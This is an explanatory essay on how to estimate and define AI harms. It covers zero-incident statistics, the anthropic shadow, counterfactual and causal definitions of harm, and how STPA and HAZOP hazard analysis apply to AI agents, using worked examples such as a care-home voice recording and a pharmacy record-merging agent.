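Experts see serious risk in some categories with few recorded incidents. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* reports a survey in which more than 270 experts rated the likely severity of harm in each subdomain from 2025 to 2030. Their top three were cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics that lead companies to cut corners. They put the chance of a severe or worse outcome at 30 to 50 per cent for each. The first has six incidents in the table, and the other two belong to groups with very few. The ratings are opinions, and experts have failed to foresee other harms, but a low incident count does not refute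 them because it measures frequency, not severity.

A database can contain many examples of a harm and still appear to have none, because nobody labelled them. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harms to workers among the 721 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in August 2024. The database had no filter for workers, so he searched for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing" and "worker death", read the results and found 57 relevant incidents. The OECD's monitor did have a tag for workers and returned 600 incidents in the United States over 19 months, although it had marked 35 per cent of them as future threats.

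### Estimating a rate from zero incidents

Suppose a company tests a system 10,000 times and the harm never occurs. If the trials are independent and the harm has the same probability *p* in each, the chance of no event in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

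If 10,000 trials produce no events, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no events in that many trials. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 50 million questions a day could pass this test and still do the harm 15,000 times a day.

Ruling out rare events takes a very large number of trials. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

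The rule of three gives an upper limit but not a best estimate. A Bayesian estimate supplies one by combining the trials with a prior, meaning what someone believed about the rate beforehand. A convenient way to express a prior is as *a* imaginary events and *b* imaginary trials without an event (statisticians call this a beta distribution). After *n* real trials with no event, the estimated rate is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*). Here are four priors for the same 10,000 trials:

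| Prior belief | *a*, *b* | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate is equally likely | 1, 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,002 |
| The rate is around 1 in 100 | 1, 99 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,100 |
| The rate is probably minute, but it could be almost any size | 0.01, 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,100 |
| The rate is around 1 in a million | 1, 999,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,010,000 |

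Two people who both start with an estimate of 1 in 100 can differ by a factor of 100 after seeing the same incident-free trials, because they disagreed about which rates were plausible. Someone who already thought the harm was a one-in-a-million event learns almost nothing from those trials.

A prior can also include the possibility that the harm cannot happen at all. Suppose a team thinks it equally likely that the harm is impossible and that it happens once in 10,000 uses. At that rate, 10,000 trials have a 37 per cent chance of producing no event, so a run without one raises the probability that the harm is impossible from 50 to 73 per cent. If the alternative is once in a million uses, the same result barely moves the probability from 50 per cent, so an empty record is much weaker evidence against rare harms than against frequent ones.

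### The chance that the next incident is of a new type

These calculations apply to one harm that someone has already named. A team may also want to know how likely the next incident is to be of a type not yet recorded. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types recorded exactly once, divided by the total number of recorded incidents.

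Suppose a hypothetical database contains 400 incidents of 30 types, and eight of those types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet in the database is 8/400, or 2 per cent.

If we remove one incident from the database and treat it as newly reported, it will look like a new type only if it was the only incident of its type. This is true of eight of the 400 incidents. We can therefore use types with one recorded incident to estimate how often a new incident will belong to a type with none.

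The estimate covers all unseen types together. It doesn't show what they are, which is most likely or how much damage they would do, so a 2 per cent chance could refer to anything from a new kind of nuisance to mass killing. The chance is per recorded incident, not per use of an AI system.

### When the assumptions fail

All three methods rely on conditions that AI incident records seldom meet. For the rule of three and the Bayesian estimate, the biggest difficulty is usually finding *n*, the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a count of harms is impossible to interpret without it. He treats self-driving cars as an exception, because regulators can obtain both the number of crashes and the miles driven. For hiring software, he cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking systems,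 but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought support related to self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from roughly 60 to 33 per cent even though the number of harmful conversations grew. With no recorded incidents and no denominator, a team cannot calculate a rate. For that reason, the software that Mengesha and colleagues use to search incident databases abstains if it finds fewer than three full matches in either of the periods it compares.

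Even when *n* is known, its value depends on the unit counted. Santoro notes that a hospital could count each output of an AI system, each decision that a clinician makes with its help, or each patient encounter in which it is active. Suppose 10,000 patients stay in a hospital, the software produces 300 outputs per stay, and nobody comes to harm. The upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 in 3,300 per stay or 1 in a million per output. Both are correct, but a vendor will probably quote the lower, per-output figure.

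The formulas also depend on somebody noticing every event. If only one event in 64 is recorded, as in the earlier illustration, the upper bound for 10,000 uses is 64 times as high, at 1.9 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

Trials are also not always independent. Ten thousand runs of nearly the same prompt may provide little more evidence than one. Attackers search for the one input that works, so a long series of ordinary uses provides little evidence about attacks. Attackers also don't disclose how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported.

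The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require a count of uses, but it depends heavily on how the categories are drawn. Suppose the invented database has 100 incidents of fraud, and an editor splits them into 40 narrower types, 20 of which have one entry. The estimate rises from 8/400 to 28/400, or 7 per cent, although no new incidents have occurred. It would be 100 per cent if every incident in the database had its own type, and zero if they all shared one. Real taxonomies also change. MIT's has 23 subdomains on the AI Incident Database's site, 24 on MIT's own site and 25 in the version RiskNet used. The rule of three has a similar weakness unless the team defines its category before looking at the records.

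Changes in capability undermine all of these methods because each assumes that the future resembles the past. Ten thousand trials of last year's model do not bound the risk from this year's model if the new one can do things the old one could not. Good–Turing assumes that the next incident comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones, but the mixture is shifting. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud and manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to unreliable systems shrank. The database's singletons may therefore reflect older technology. The filters add to the error because a type of harm that never gets through them contributes no singletons.

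The calculations are still useful in controlled testing, where a company keeps the system unchanged, defines the harm beforehand, counts the trials and checks every result. Public incident databases meet none of these conditions.

### The anthropic shadow

A harm that would leave nobody to record it raises a separate problem. Scientists use traces of past asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars to estimate how often such disasters happen, but people can study only a past that allowed them to exist. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that people will therefore systematically underestimate how often disasters that destroy observers happen.

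In an example that works like the paper's simplest model but uses invented numbers, life is developing on 1,000 planets. Each has a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and a planet that suffers one has a 10 per cent chance of still producing observers. On average, 500 planets escape and 50 of the other 500 recover, so 550 have observers. Those observers will find traces of a catastrophe on only 50 of the 550 planets, or 9 per cent. Scientists who took 9 per cent as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. The missing part of the record is the "shadow". If no planet ever recovered, every surviving scientist would find an empty record, whatever the true risk.

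In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion. He accepts that nobody could discover a catastrophe that had wiped out all life, but denies that this biases an estimate based on the historical record. He argues mainly that people should reason from all their evidence, including the fact that they are alive.

Suppose that no planet recovers from a catastrophe and that the risk of one is either 50 per cent or 1 per cent. Out of 1,000 planets, the higher risk leaves about 500 with observers and the lower risk leaves about 990. All of these observers find an empty record whichever risk is true, but there are almost twice as many of them if the risk is low. Someone who began with even odds and then counted their own survival as evidence should now put the probability of the lower risk at 990/1,490, or 66 per cent. Ordinary statistics gives the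 same result for one trial without an event. The anthropic shadow appears only if people take their survival for granted before they look at the record, and so discard the evidence that their survival provides.

The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that survival can be evidence even though nobody could have observed the alternative. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have noticed being dead. Thomas's argument therefore seems stronger than the objection that survival cannot be evidence, although philosophers still disagree about how to treat evidence of one's own existence.

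For AI, the dispute matters only for harms that would kill everyone or nearly everyone, and even if Thomas is right, the record is weak evidence of safety from those harms. Ten years without such a catastrophe, treated as ten independent trials, rule out only an annual risk above about 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The years are also not comparable trials, because the systems in use in the tenth year can do far more than those in the first.

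## Defining harm by conditions instead of examples

An intensional definition states conditions, so it can cover things that nobody has encountered or recorded. For example, we can use "divisible by seven" to classify numbers that no one has ever written down.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an event harms a person if she is worse off, on balance, than she would have been without it. The definition does not specify a type of injury, technology or victim.

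Suppose a widow in a care home hears a recording of her dead husband's voice and skips supper to wait for him. The recording harmed her if she would have eaten without it and nothing else about the evening makes up for the missed meal. Applying this test doesn't require the speech company's incident file.

The counterfactual test compares the outcome with what would otherwise have happened, which can differ a good deal from how things stood before. *Owner-Harm* (2026), a threat model for AI agents, uses the earlier state instead, so an agent harms its owner if its actions leave the owner with lower utility (a number for how well off someone is) than at the start. Suppose an agent sells its owner's $100 of shares for $90 during a crash, and without the sale they would have fallen to $40. The before-and-after test counts this as harm, while the counterfactual test counts it as a $50 benefit.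 If the shares would instead have risen to $120 and the agent steals $15, the owner still has $105, more than at the start, so only the counterfactual test counts the theft as harm.

### Where the simple version goes wrong

The counterfactual test counts some failures to benefit as harms. In an example philosophers have used, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would have been, so by this test Batman harmed him, although most people would say that Batman merely failed to do him a favour. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) treats such cases as one of the most serious challenges to the definition. Under a safety rule with this flaw, a speech company would be at fault for every hospice it did not give its product to for free.

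Pre-emption causes the opposite error. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and under the test it did not harm him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a military version. A drone has to identify which of two neighbouring camps holds rebels who are about to massacre the refugees in the other, and it bombs the refugees by mistake. The rebels would otherwise have killed them all, yet the drone plainly harmed them. An AI company could exploit the same error to argue that its product did no harm because a competitor would have released something just as bad a week later.

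The third difficulty is choosing a baseline, the situation to which people compare what happened. Suppose a customer eats at a restaurant and leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, it sounds reasonable to say that the customer harmed the waiter. In much of Europe it doesn't, even though the waiter misses out on the same amount of money.

Philosophers disagree about how to repair the account, or whether to keep it. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a revised version that he argues can handle pre-emption. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* traces several of the objections to the mistake of judging every act by the same criterion when only some alternatives are relevant in a given situation. Ben Bradley, who pressed the golf club objection, concluded that harm is a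 "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

### Two formal definitions

Beckers and colleagues think much of the trouble comes from leaving the word "cause" undefined. They define it with a causal model, a set of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. To find out what would have happened if something had been different, a modeller sets one variable by hand and recalculates the rest.

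Their definition of harm uses these symbols:

- *X* is the event or decision, *x* is what actually happened and *x*′ is an alternative.
- *O* is the outcome for the person, *o* is the actual outcome and *o*′ is a different one.
- **u**(*o*) is the utility of the outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.
- *d* is the default utility, the level below which an outcome can count as harm.

The event *X* = *x* harms the person if it meets two conditions:

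1. **u**(*o*) < *d*, so the person ends up below the default.
2. *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′, and **u**(*o*) < **u**(*o*′), so the event caused this outcome in place of a better one.

Robin is not harmed by not receiving the golf clubs, because he never falls below the default. He had no reason to expect new clubs, so the default is his life without them. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season for years, a higher default would be plausible, and not receiving the clubs would then count as harm.

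Handling pre-emption requires the definition of cause, which lets modellers hold some other variables at their actual values when they change *x* to *x*′. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If a modeller holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and removes the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and, because being alive is the default, harmed him.

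This freedom to hold things fixed can also lead to a finding of harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who does not swim out to save a drowning soldier. An enemy marksman then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried, that marksman would have held his fire, but a second one would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second marksman did not shoot, the soldier survives the imagined rescue, so the officer's inaction counts as harm even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

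Richens and colleagues measure the amount of harm, and compare with a default action instead of a default utility. For outcomes that can take only a few values, their formula is:

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*ₐ̄ = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

- *a* is the action taken and *ā* is the default action.
- *x* now stands for the circumstances, which the action cannot affect.
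- *y* is the actual outcome and *y*\* is an outcome that might have followed the default action. The sum (Σ) runs over every possible *y*\*.
- P(…) is the probability, calculated from a causal model, that the default action would have led to *y*\*, given everything that actually happened.
- *U* is the person's utility.

The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default, so gains to some people can't cancel losses to others. To estimate an action's harm beforehand, a modeller averages *h* over its possible outcomes.

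To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues count only effects along chosen causal paths. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have, they ignore Alice's effect on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers can tailor the result by choosing the paths. Their own definition leaves modellers a similar choice in setting the default utility.

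### A harm with no precedent, in numbers

Suppose a care home has 100 widowed residents with dementia (the figures are invented). When the home plays nothing in the evening, 70 eat supper and 30 are too distressed to eat. The home can play each resident a message in the dead spouse's voice, which calms all 30. But one in five residents, distressed or not, takes the message literally and waits for the spouse instead of eating. The home could also play music, which calms ten of the distressed residents and disturbs nobody.

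With the voice, 56 of the 70 who would have eaten anyway still eat, and 14 wait. Of the 30 distressed residents, 24 now eat and six wait. In this example, eating has a utility of 1, not eating has a utility of 0, and silence is the default action.

| Option | Eat supper | Miss it but would have eaten in silence | Eat it but would not have in silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Spouse's voice | 80 | 14 | 24 |
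| Music | 80 | 0 | 10 |

The expected harm is 14/100 × 1, or 0.14, for the voice and zero for the music. The calculation doesn't require that a copied voice has ever harmed anyone.

A manager who counted only suppers would rate the voice and the music equally. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the gain in utility over the default, which for the voice is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10. A system that maximises utility alone will therefore accept any amount of harm for an equal amount of benefit. They propose that the system instead maximise *U* − λ*h*, where *h* is the expected harm and λ sets the extra weight given to harm. With λ = 1, the voice scores 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66, below silence at 0.70 and music at 0.80.

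They also applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole that other researchers had fitted to trial data. In the model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

Richens and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. This applies to a developer who tries to avoid causal models by adding penalties for outcomes that past experience has linked to harm. Retraining the system does not help if the objective stays the same. The theorem establishes that such a change exists, but not how likely it is in practice.

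The two definitions give different results for the music. Suppose the model lists all three options (silence, music and the voice), the default utility is that of a resident who eats, and taking the message literally is unrelated to whether music calms someone. Twenty residents miss supper when the home plays music, and 16 of them would have eaten with the voice. The music harms those 16 under Beckers and colleagues' definition. The voice also harms 16, including two of the distressed residents who wait for their spouses but would have eaten with music. Music is therefore as harmful as the voice if the home owes each resident the best evening it could have arranged, but harmless if it owes them only an evening no worse than silence.

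### What the definitions leave to the modeller

Applying either definition requires a causal model, a set of utilities and a default. In the care home example, the model included the fact that one resident in five would wait for a dead spouse, which nobody would have known before the first evening.

A trial could put an upper limit on the harm but could not measure it. If the home played the voice to half the residents, chosen at random, about 80 per cent of them would eat, against 70 per cent of the others. Richens and colleagues give an upper bound on the share harmed, which is the smaller of the share who eat in silence and the share who miss supper with the voice. Here it is 20 per cent. But the music would produce the same two percentages while harming nobody, so the home could not tell from the trial whether the voice harmed 14 per cent of residents or none.

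Even this trial works only if someone counts suppers. A team that thought of the voice as a treatment for distress would probably record only distress, find that all 30 distressed residents became calm, and calculate a harm of zero. The arithmetic would be correct, but the model would have no variable for meals. An unknown harm may be missing from the model, as it is from the incident file, because nobody thought of it.

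The definition in words is more reliable for recognising harm after the event than for predicting it, because prediction requires someone to think of the outcome first. A nurse who notices that the widow has stopped eating can ask whether she would have eaten without the recording, and can recognise the harm even though no model predicted it.

A model can also leave out options. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer allowed the car only two choices, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. Beckers and colleagues say that the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because strict harm also requires the alternative to be no worse for him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would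 have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting Bob as a third choice, and he is as good a driver as he believes, the car strictly harmed him.

Using utilities to define harm requires deciding whose preferences count. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's, but they would allow the parent's when a parent refuses a child ice cream. It is also not obvious how to combine harms to many people. In their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they treat this as a separate problem and argue that adding up each person's harm, weighted by its probability, is not always appropriate.

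These gaps matter for proposals that build on the definitions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests a definition with a default utility as a starting point for safety specifications, which engineers could verify against a world model. The verification would cover only the harms that the world model can represent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to the AI's own internal model. An AI that believed copied voices only ever calm people would expect no harm from the recording, however carefully its designers had defined harm.

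### Young's impossibility argument

In *What is Harm?* (2025), Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, uses information theory to argue that nobody can completely specify harm for any system in which harm is "external" to the specification. If Young is right, adding the missing variables would not fully solve the problem.

Pick a case at random from everything that a system might do. Let *O* be the true answer to whether it is harmful, and let *S* be the specification's verdict. (Young uses the letter *I* for the specification.) The entropy H(*O*) measures in bits how uncertain someone is about the true answer beforehand. If half of all cases are harmful, it is 1 bit. The mutual information I(*O*; *S*) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once someone knows the verdict:

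I(*O*; *S*) = H(*O*) − H(*O* | *S*)

The last term is the uncertainty about harm that remains after the specification is applied. Young's theorem states that I(*O*; *S*) < H(*O*), so this term is always greater than zero.

The formula alone does not imply this. If the verdict always determines the true answer, H(*O* | *S*) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy. Young acknowledges that equality would mean the specification fully determines harm, but rules it out by assuming that harm is external. The theorem therefore depends on assuming that no specification settles every case, which is very close to its conclusion.

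The assumption is not enough in one ordinary sense of "external". Suppose a bridge collapses under any lorry heavier than 40 tonnes and holds every lighter one. This limit is a fact about the steel and would exist even if nobody had written a rule. A sign that bans lorries over 40 tonnes still matches the limit exactly, so the mutual information equals the entropy.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, adds the condition that the entropy H(*O*) is greater than zero and describes this as ambiguity or dependence on context. But H(*O*) is also greater than zero for the lorries, because some are too heavy and others are not. Young also cites the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. This implies that I(*O*; *S*) is at most H(*O*), but Young needs it to be strictly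 less.

The proof would work with a stronger premise, that the facts a specification can use do not settle whether something is harmful. For example, two residents might have identical records, but one might enjoy waiting for her husband while the other pines for hers. No rule based on the records can give the right answer for both, so the data processing inequality does establish a strict gap in this case. The premise is plausible for many harms, but whether it holds depends on the particular case and the information available. Young suggests estimating the entropy of harm from how often people disagree about ethical scenarios. People could also disagree because some of them misread the scenario or reasoned badly, so disagreement alone would not show that the facts leave the answer open.

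If we grant the premise, every specification will misjudge some cases or leave them undecided. This is true of both lists of past incidents and general conditions, so it is no reason to prefer a list. How much it matters depends on the size of the gap. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scripts that customers submit to the speech company are harmful, and its rules block 90 of those and no harmless ones. The entropy of whether a script is harmful is about 0.47 bits, and its mutual information with the rules' decisions is about 0.39 bits, or 83 per cent of the entropy. The rules are incomplete in Young's sense, but they still block most harmful scripts.

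Young proposes this percentage as a measure of how well developers have aligned a system. It can mislead because it measures how well the verdicts separate harmful cases from harmless ones, not how much harm gets through. If the company blocked every script, no harmful script would play, but the measure would fall to zero because the verdict would carry no information. The measure also gives failing to prevent a missed supper the same weight as failing to prevent a death.

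Young's response is to add physical limits, such as caps on a machine's speed, force and reach. A circuit breaker, for example, trips when the current is too high, regardless of the software's commands. Such limits can prevent a harm that nobody has named if it requires more force or speed than they allow. They would not have helped in the care home, where the harm came from a voice speaking quietly beside a bed.

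### Open texture

Even a condition that fits every known case can be unclear in a new one. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in his paper *Verifiability* (1945). He imagined a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it had died. The ordinary use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it would still be one. Waismann distinguished this from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" is already unclear for some piles of sand, whereas "cat" may be clear until something strange turns up. Adding detail to the definition settles only the cases that people can think of.

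The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule forbidding vehicles in a park plainly covers cars and buses, but the people who wrote it may never have considered an electrically powered toy car. Hart thought that officials who meet such a case have to weigh the peace of the park against the children's enjoyment and choose, and that their choice settles a question the rule's writers had not foreseen.

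"Worse off than she would otherwise have been" has the same open texture, as do the written principles that some developers use to train AI models. Suppose the widow comes to enjoy the messages so much that she no longer wants to see her living friends. She is better off by her current preferences but worse off by the ones she had a year ago, and the definition does not specify which to use. The definition is also hard to apply to her husband. He never agreed to have his voice copied, but he died before anyone made the recording, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether anything can make a dead person worse off.

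A company with a rule against scripts that leave anyone worse off would have to decide whether "anyone" includes him. It might decide badly, or only after the recording had played for months. Under the speech company's three original rules, it would never have to consider the question.

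## Deriving safety criteria from losses to be prevented

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI agent to tidy its customer records. Many customers have two records because they registered at two branches, and the agent will be able to merge them. "The agent must not leave anyone worse off" is a sensible principle, but a tester can't check it as it stands. The chain also has no incidents to draw on, because it has never used such an agent.

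Engineers in other industries have methods for this situation, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts with the losses people want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed the theory behind it in the early 2000s. Older methods mostly look for components that might fail. The *STPA Handbook* also covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, even when none of them has failed. In the pharmacy, the agent could merge records exactly as instructed, the database could store them correctly, and a customer could still go home with a medicine she is allergic to.

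### From a loss to a criterion

The analysts first name the losses. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a loss as someone disregarding or violating something a stakeholder values. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this definition into a procedure in which analysts list everyone the system affects, write down what each of them values, and state the violation of each value as a loss. The pharmacy's customers value their health, so one loss is that a medicine injures a customer. They also value privacy, so another is that a stranger sees a customer's medical details. Neither statement mentions the agent, and analysts can write both even if neither loss has ever happened.

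The second step is to find the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system. For the first loss, one hazard is that a pharmacist sees a record that omits an allergy the customer has reported. The worst conditions would be that a doctor prescribes penicillin and the customer is too ill to object. The chain controls its records but not these conditions. Rismani and colleagues give the similar example of a firm repairing a roof, which can put up a fence on that roof but not on the house next door.

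The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A data manager instructs the agent, the agent sends the database a command to merge two records, and the database returns the result. A pharmacist reads the record and decides whether to hand over the medicine. The analysts can already see a weakness in the diagram, since a pharmacist who spots a bad merge has no way to tell the data manager.

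Every command in the diagram can be unsafe in four ways, which Thomas (2013), Leveson's colleague at MIT, lists in a set of slides. Here they are for the command to merge two records:

| How the command can be unsafe | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when safety requires it | A customer still has two records, and the pharmacist opens the one without her allergy |
| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | The agent keeps the newer record, which lists no allergies, and discards the older one, which does |
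| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent merges two records while a branch is entering a new allergy, which never reaches the merged record |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The merge breaks off after the agent has deleted one record but before it has copied the allergies across |

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could come about. In the second row, the agent may have read an empty allergy box as "no allergies" when it meant that nobody had asked. The analysts can now state a constraint, which is that a merge must never remove a reported allergy, and turn it into a criterion:

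*When a merge ends, for whatever reason, the remaining records must list every allergy that the original records listed. The permitted number of exceptions is zero.*

A tester can check this by running 10,000 merges in a copy of the database and deliberately interrupting some of them. A short program outside the agent can compare the lists at every real merge and undo any merge that fails the check. The criterion covers the second and fourth rows whether the cause is a misunderstanding, a software bug or a malicious instruction hidden in a record.

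The criterion doesn't cover the other two rows, so the chain would need more criteria, such as a deadline for dealing with duplicates. Another drawback is that if the agent mistakes a father and son with the same name for one person, the son's record will wrongly list his father's penicillin allergy, and he may get a less suitable antibiotic. The son may also see his father's medical details, which is the second loss and would need a separate analysis to prevent.

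### A tested example

Doshi and colleagues did a similar analysis of an agent that resolves clashes in an office calendar. It can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. Each tool works as intended, but the agent moves the meeting and discloses details of the appointment to colleagues in the email about the change.

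The initial requirement was that emails contain only essential details and no private information unless the user authorises it. A language model might interpret that in several ways, so a stricter specification replaced it. Under this specification, all details of an event must be kept from people who are not attending it, and no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient. A second specification requires the agent to email every attendee directly after it changes an event.

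Doshi and colleagues checked the rules by modelling the system in Alloy, a language whose software searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify people under the rules. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave the agent useful, but it comes from a model of the agent, and the team had yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a real one. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because the rules won't block the title of the appointment if somebody marks it as public.

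Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job, like the pharmacy's, because they think it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. A chatbot that millions of people use for any purpose affects far more kinds of people than either agent, and its most important output is text, which doesn't divide neatly into commands.

### HAZOP and comparisons between methods

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, starts from what each part of a system is meant to do. A team applies a fixed list of guide words to each function in turn. Suppose an agent's function is to copy the allergies from an old record to a new one. The team would consider whether the agent could copy nothing ("none"), add allergies from a third customer's record ("more"), or copy the empty list over the full one ("reverse").

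The guide words make it easy to think of departures from the design, including some whose consequences nobody had considered. They help less when a function works as intended and still does harm. The speaker in the care home played the right message beside the widow's bed at the right time, so a team could have gone through every guide word without noticing that she had not eaten her supper. An STPA team might have noticed if somebody had listed harm to her health as a loss to be prevented.

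Few studies have compared how many hazards the methods find, and their results conflict. Leveson (2003), assessing her own method, reported that STPA was more complete than a fault tree analysis, in which engineers reason back from one accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Sulaman et al., in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, applied STPA to a collision avoidance system for cars and found 14 inadequate commands or events in the first step, with what they considered moderate effort.

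In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues then analysed the same car system with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider how each component could fail. The two methods gave similar results, but Sulaman worked on both studies, so the first analysis may have influenced the second. For an autonomous boat, *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) found that STPA with a security extension could take longer than a method related to FMEA but helped analysts identify more hazards.

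These are single case studies, and the counts depend on how finely each team divides its hazards, so they don't establish that STPA finds more hazards than the other methods. None of the studies shows how many hazards all the methods missed.

### STPA for frontier AI

The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have published frameworks for managing risk. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that these frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. More broadly, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

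Mylius applied STPA to one published scenario, in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research, and concluded that the method can identify causes of harm that an unstructured analysis may miss. He was the only analyst in this demonstration. He also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would "likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for so little work, although important defects are easier to recognise after an incident than before.

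Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three quite different systems: software that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the main steps carried over but needed adapting. This took considerable work. The lead author met two researchers every month for eight months to study the insulin program, and held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people to study the image generators.

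The image generators also illustrate a problem with the first step, because people disagree about whether many of the harms attributed to AI are losses, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is one. An illustrator may consider a generated picture in her style theft, while the person who generated it considers it a compliment. STPA has no procedure for deciding who is right, but it requires analysts to write down whose values they included, so that others can object.

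### Predicted harms and recorded harms

One way to judge whether people can foresee harms is to compare their predictions with the incidents that followed. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected 461,181 model cards (documents describing AI models) from the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024 and used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk. They compared these with 967 risks that MIT's AI Risk Repository had gathered from researchers' frameworks and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

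The table gives the share of each collection that falls into each category. The first row combines two categories, and its figure for researchers comes from subtraction.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content; technical failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
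| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

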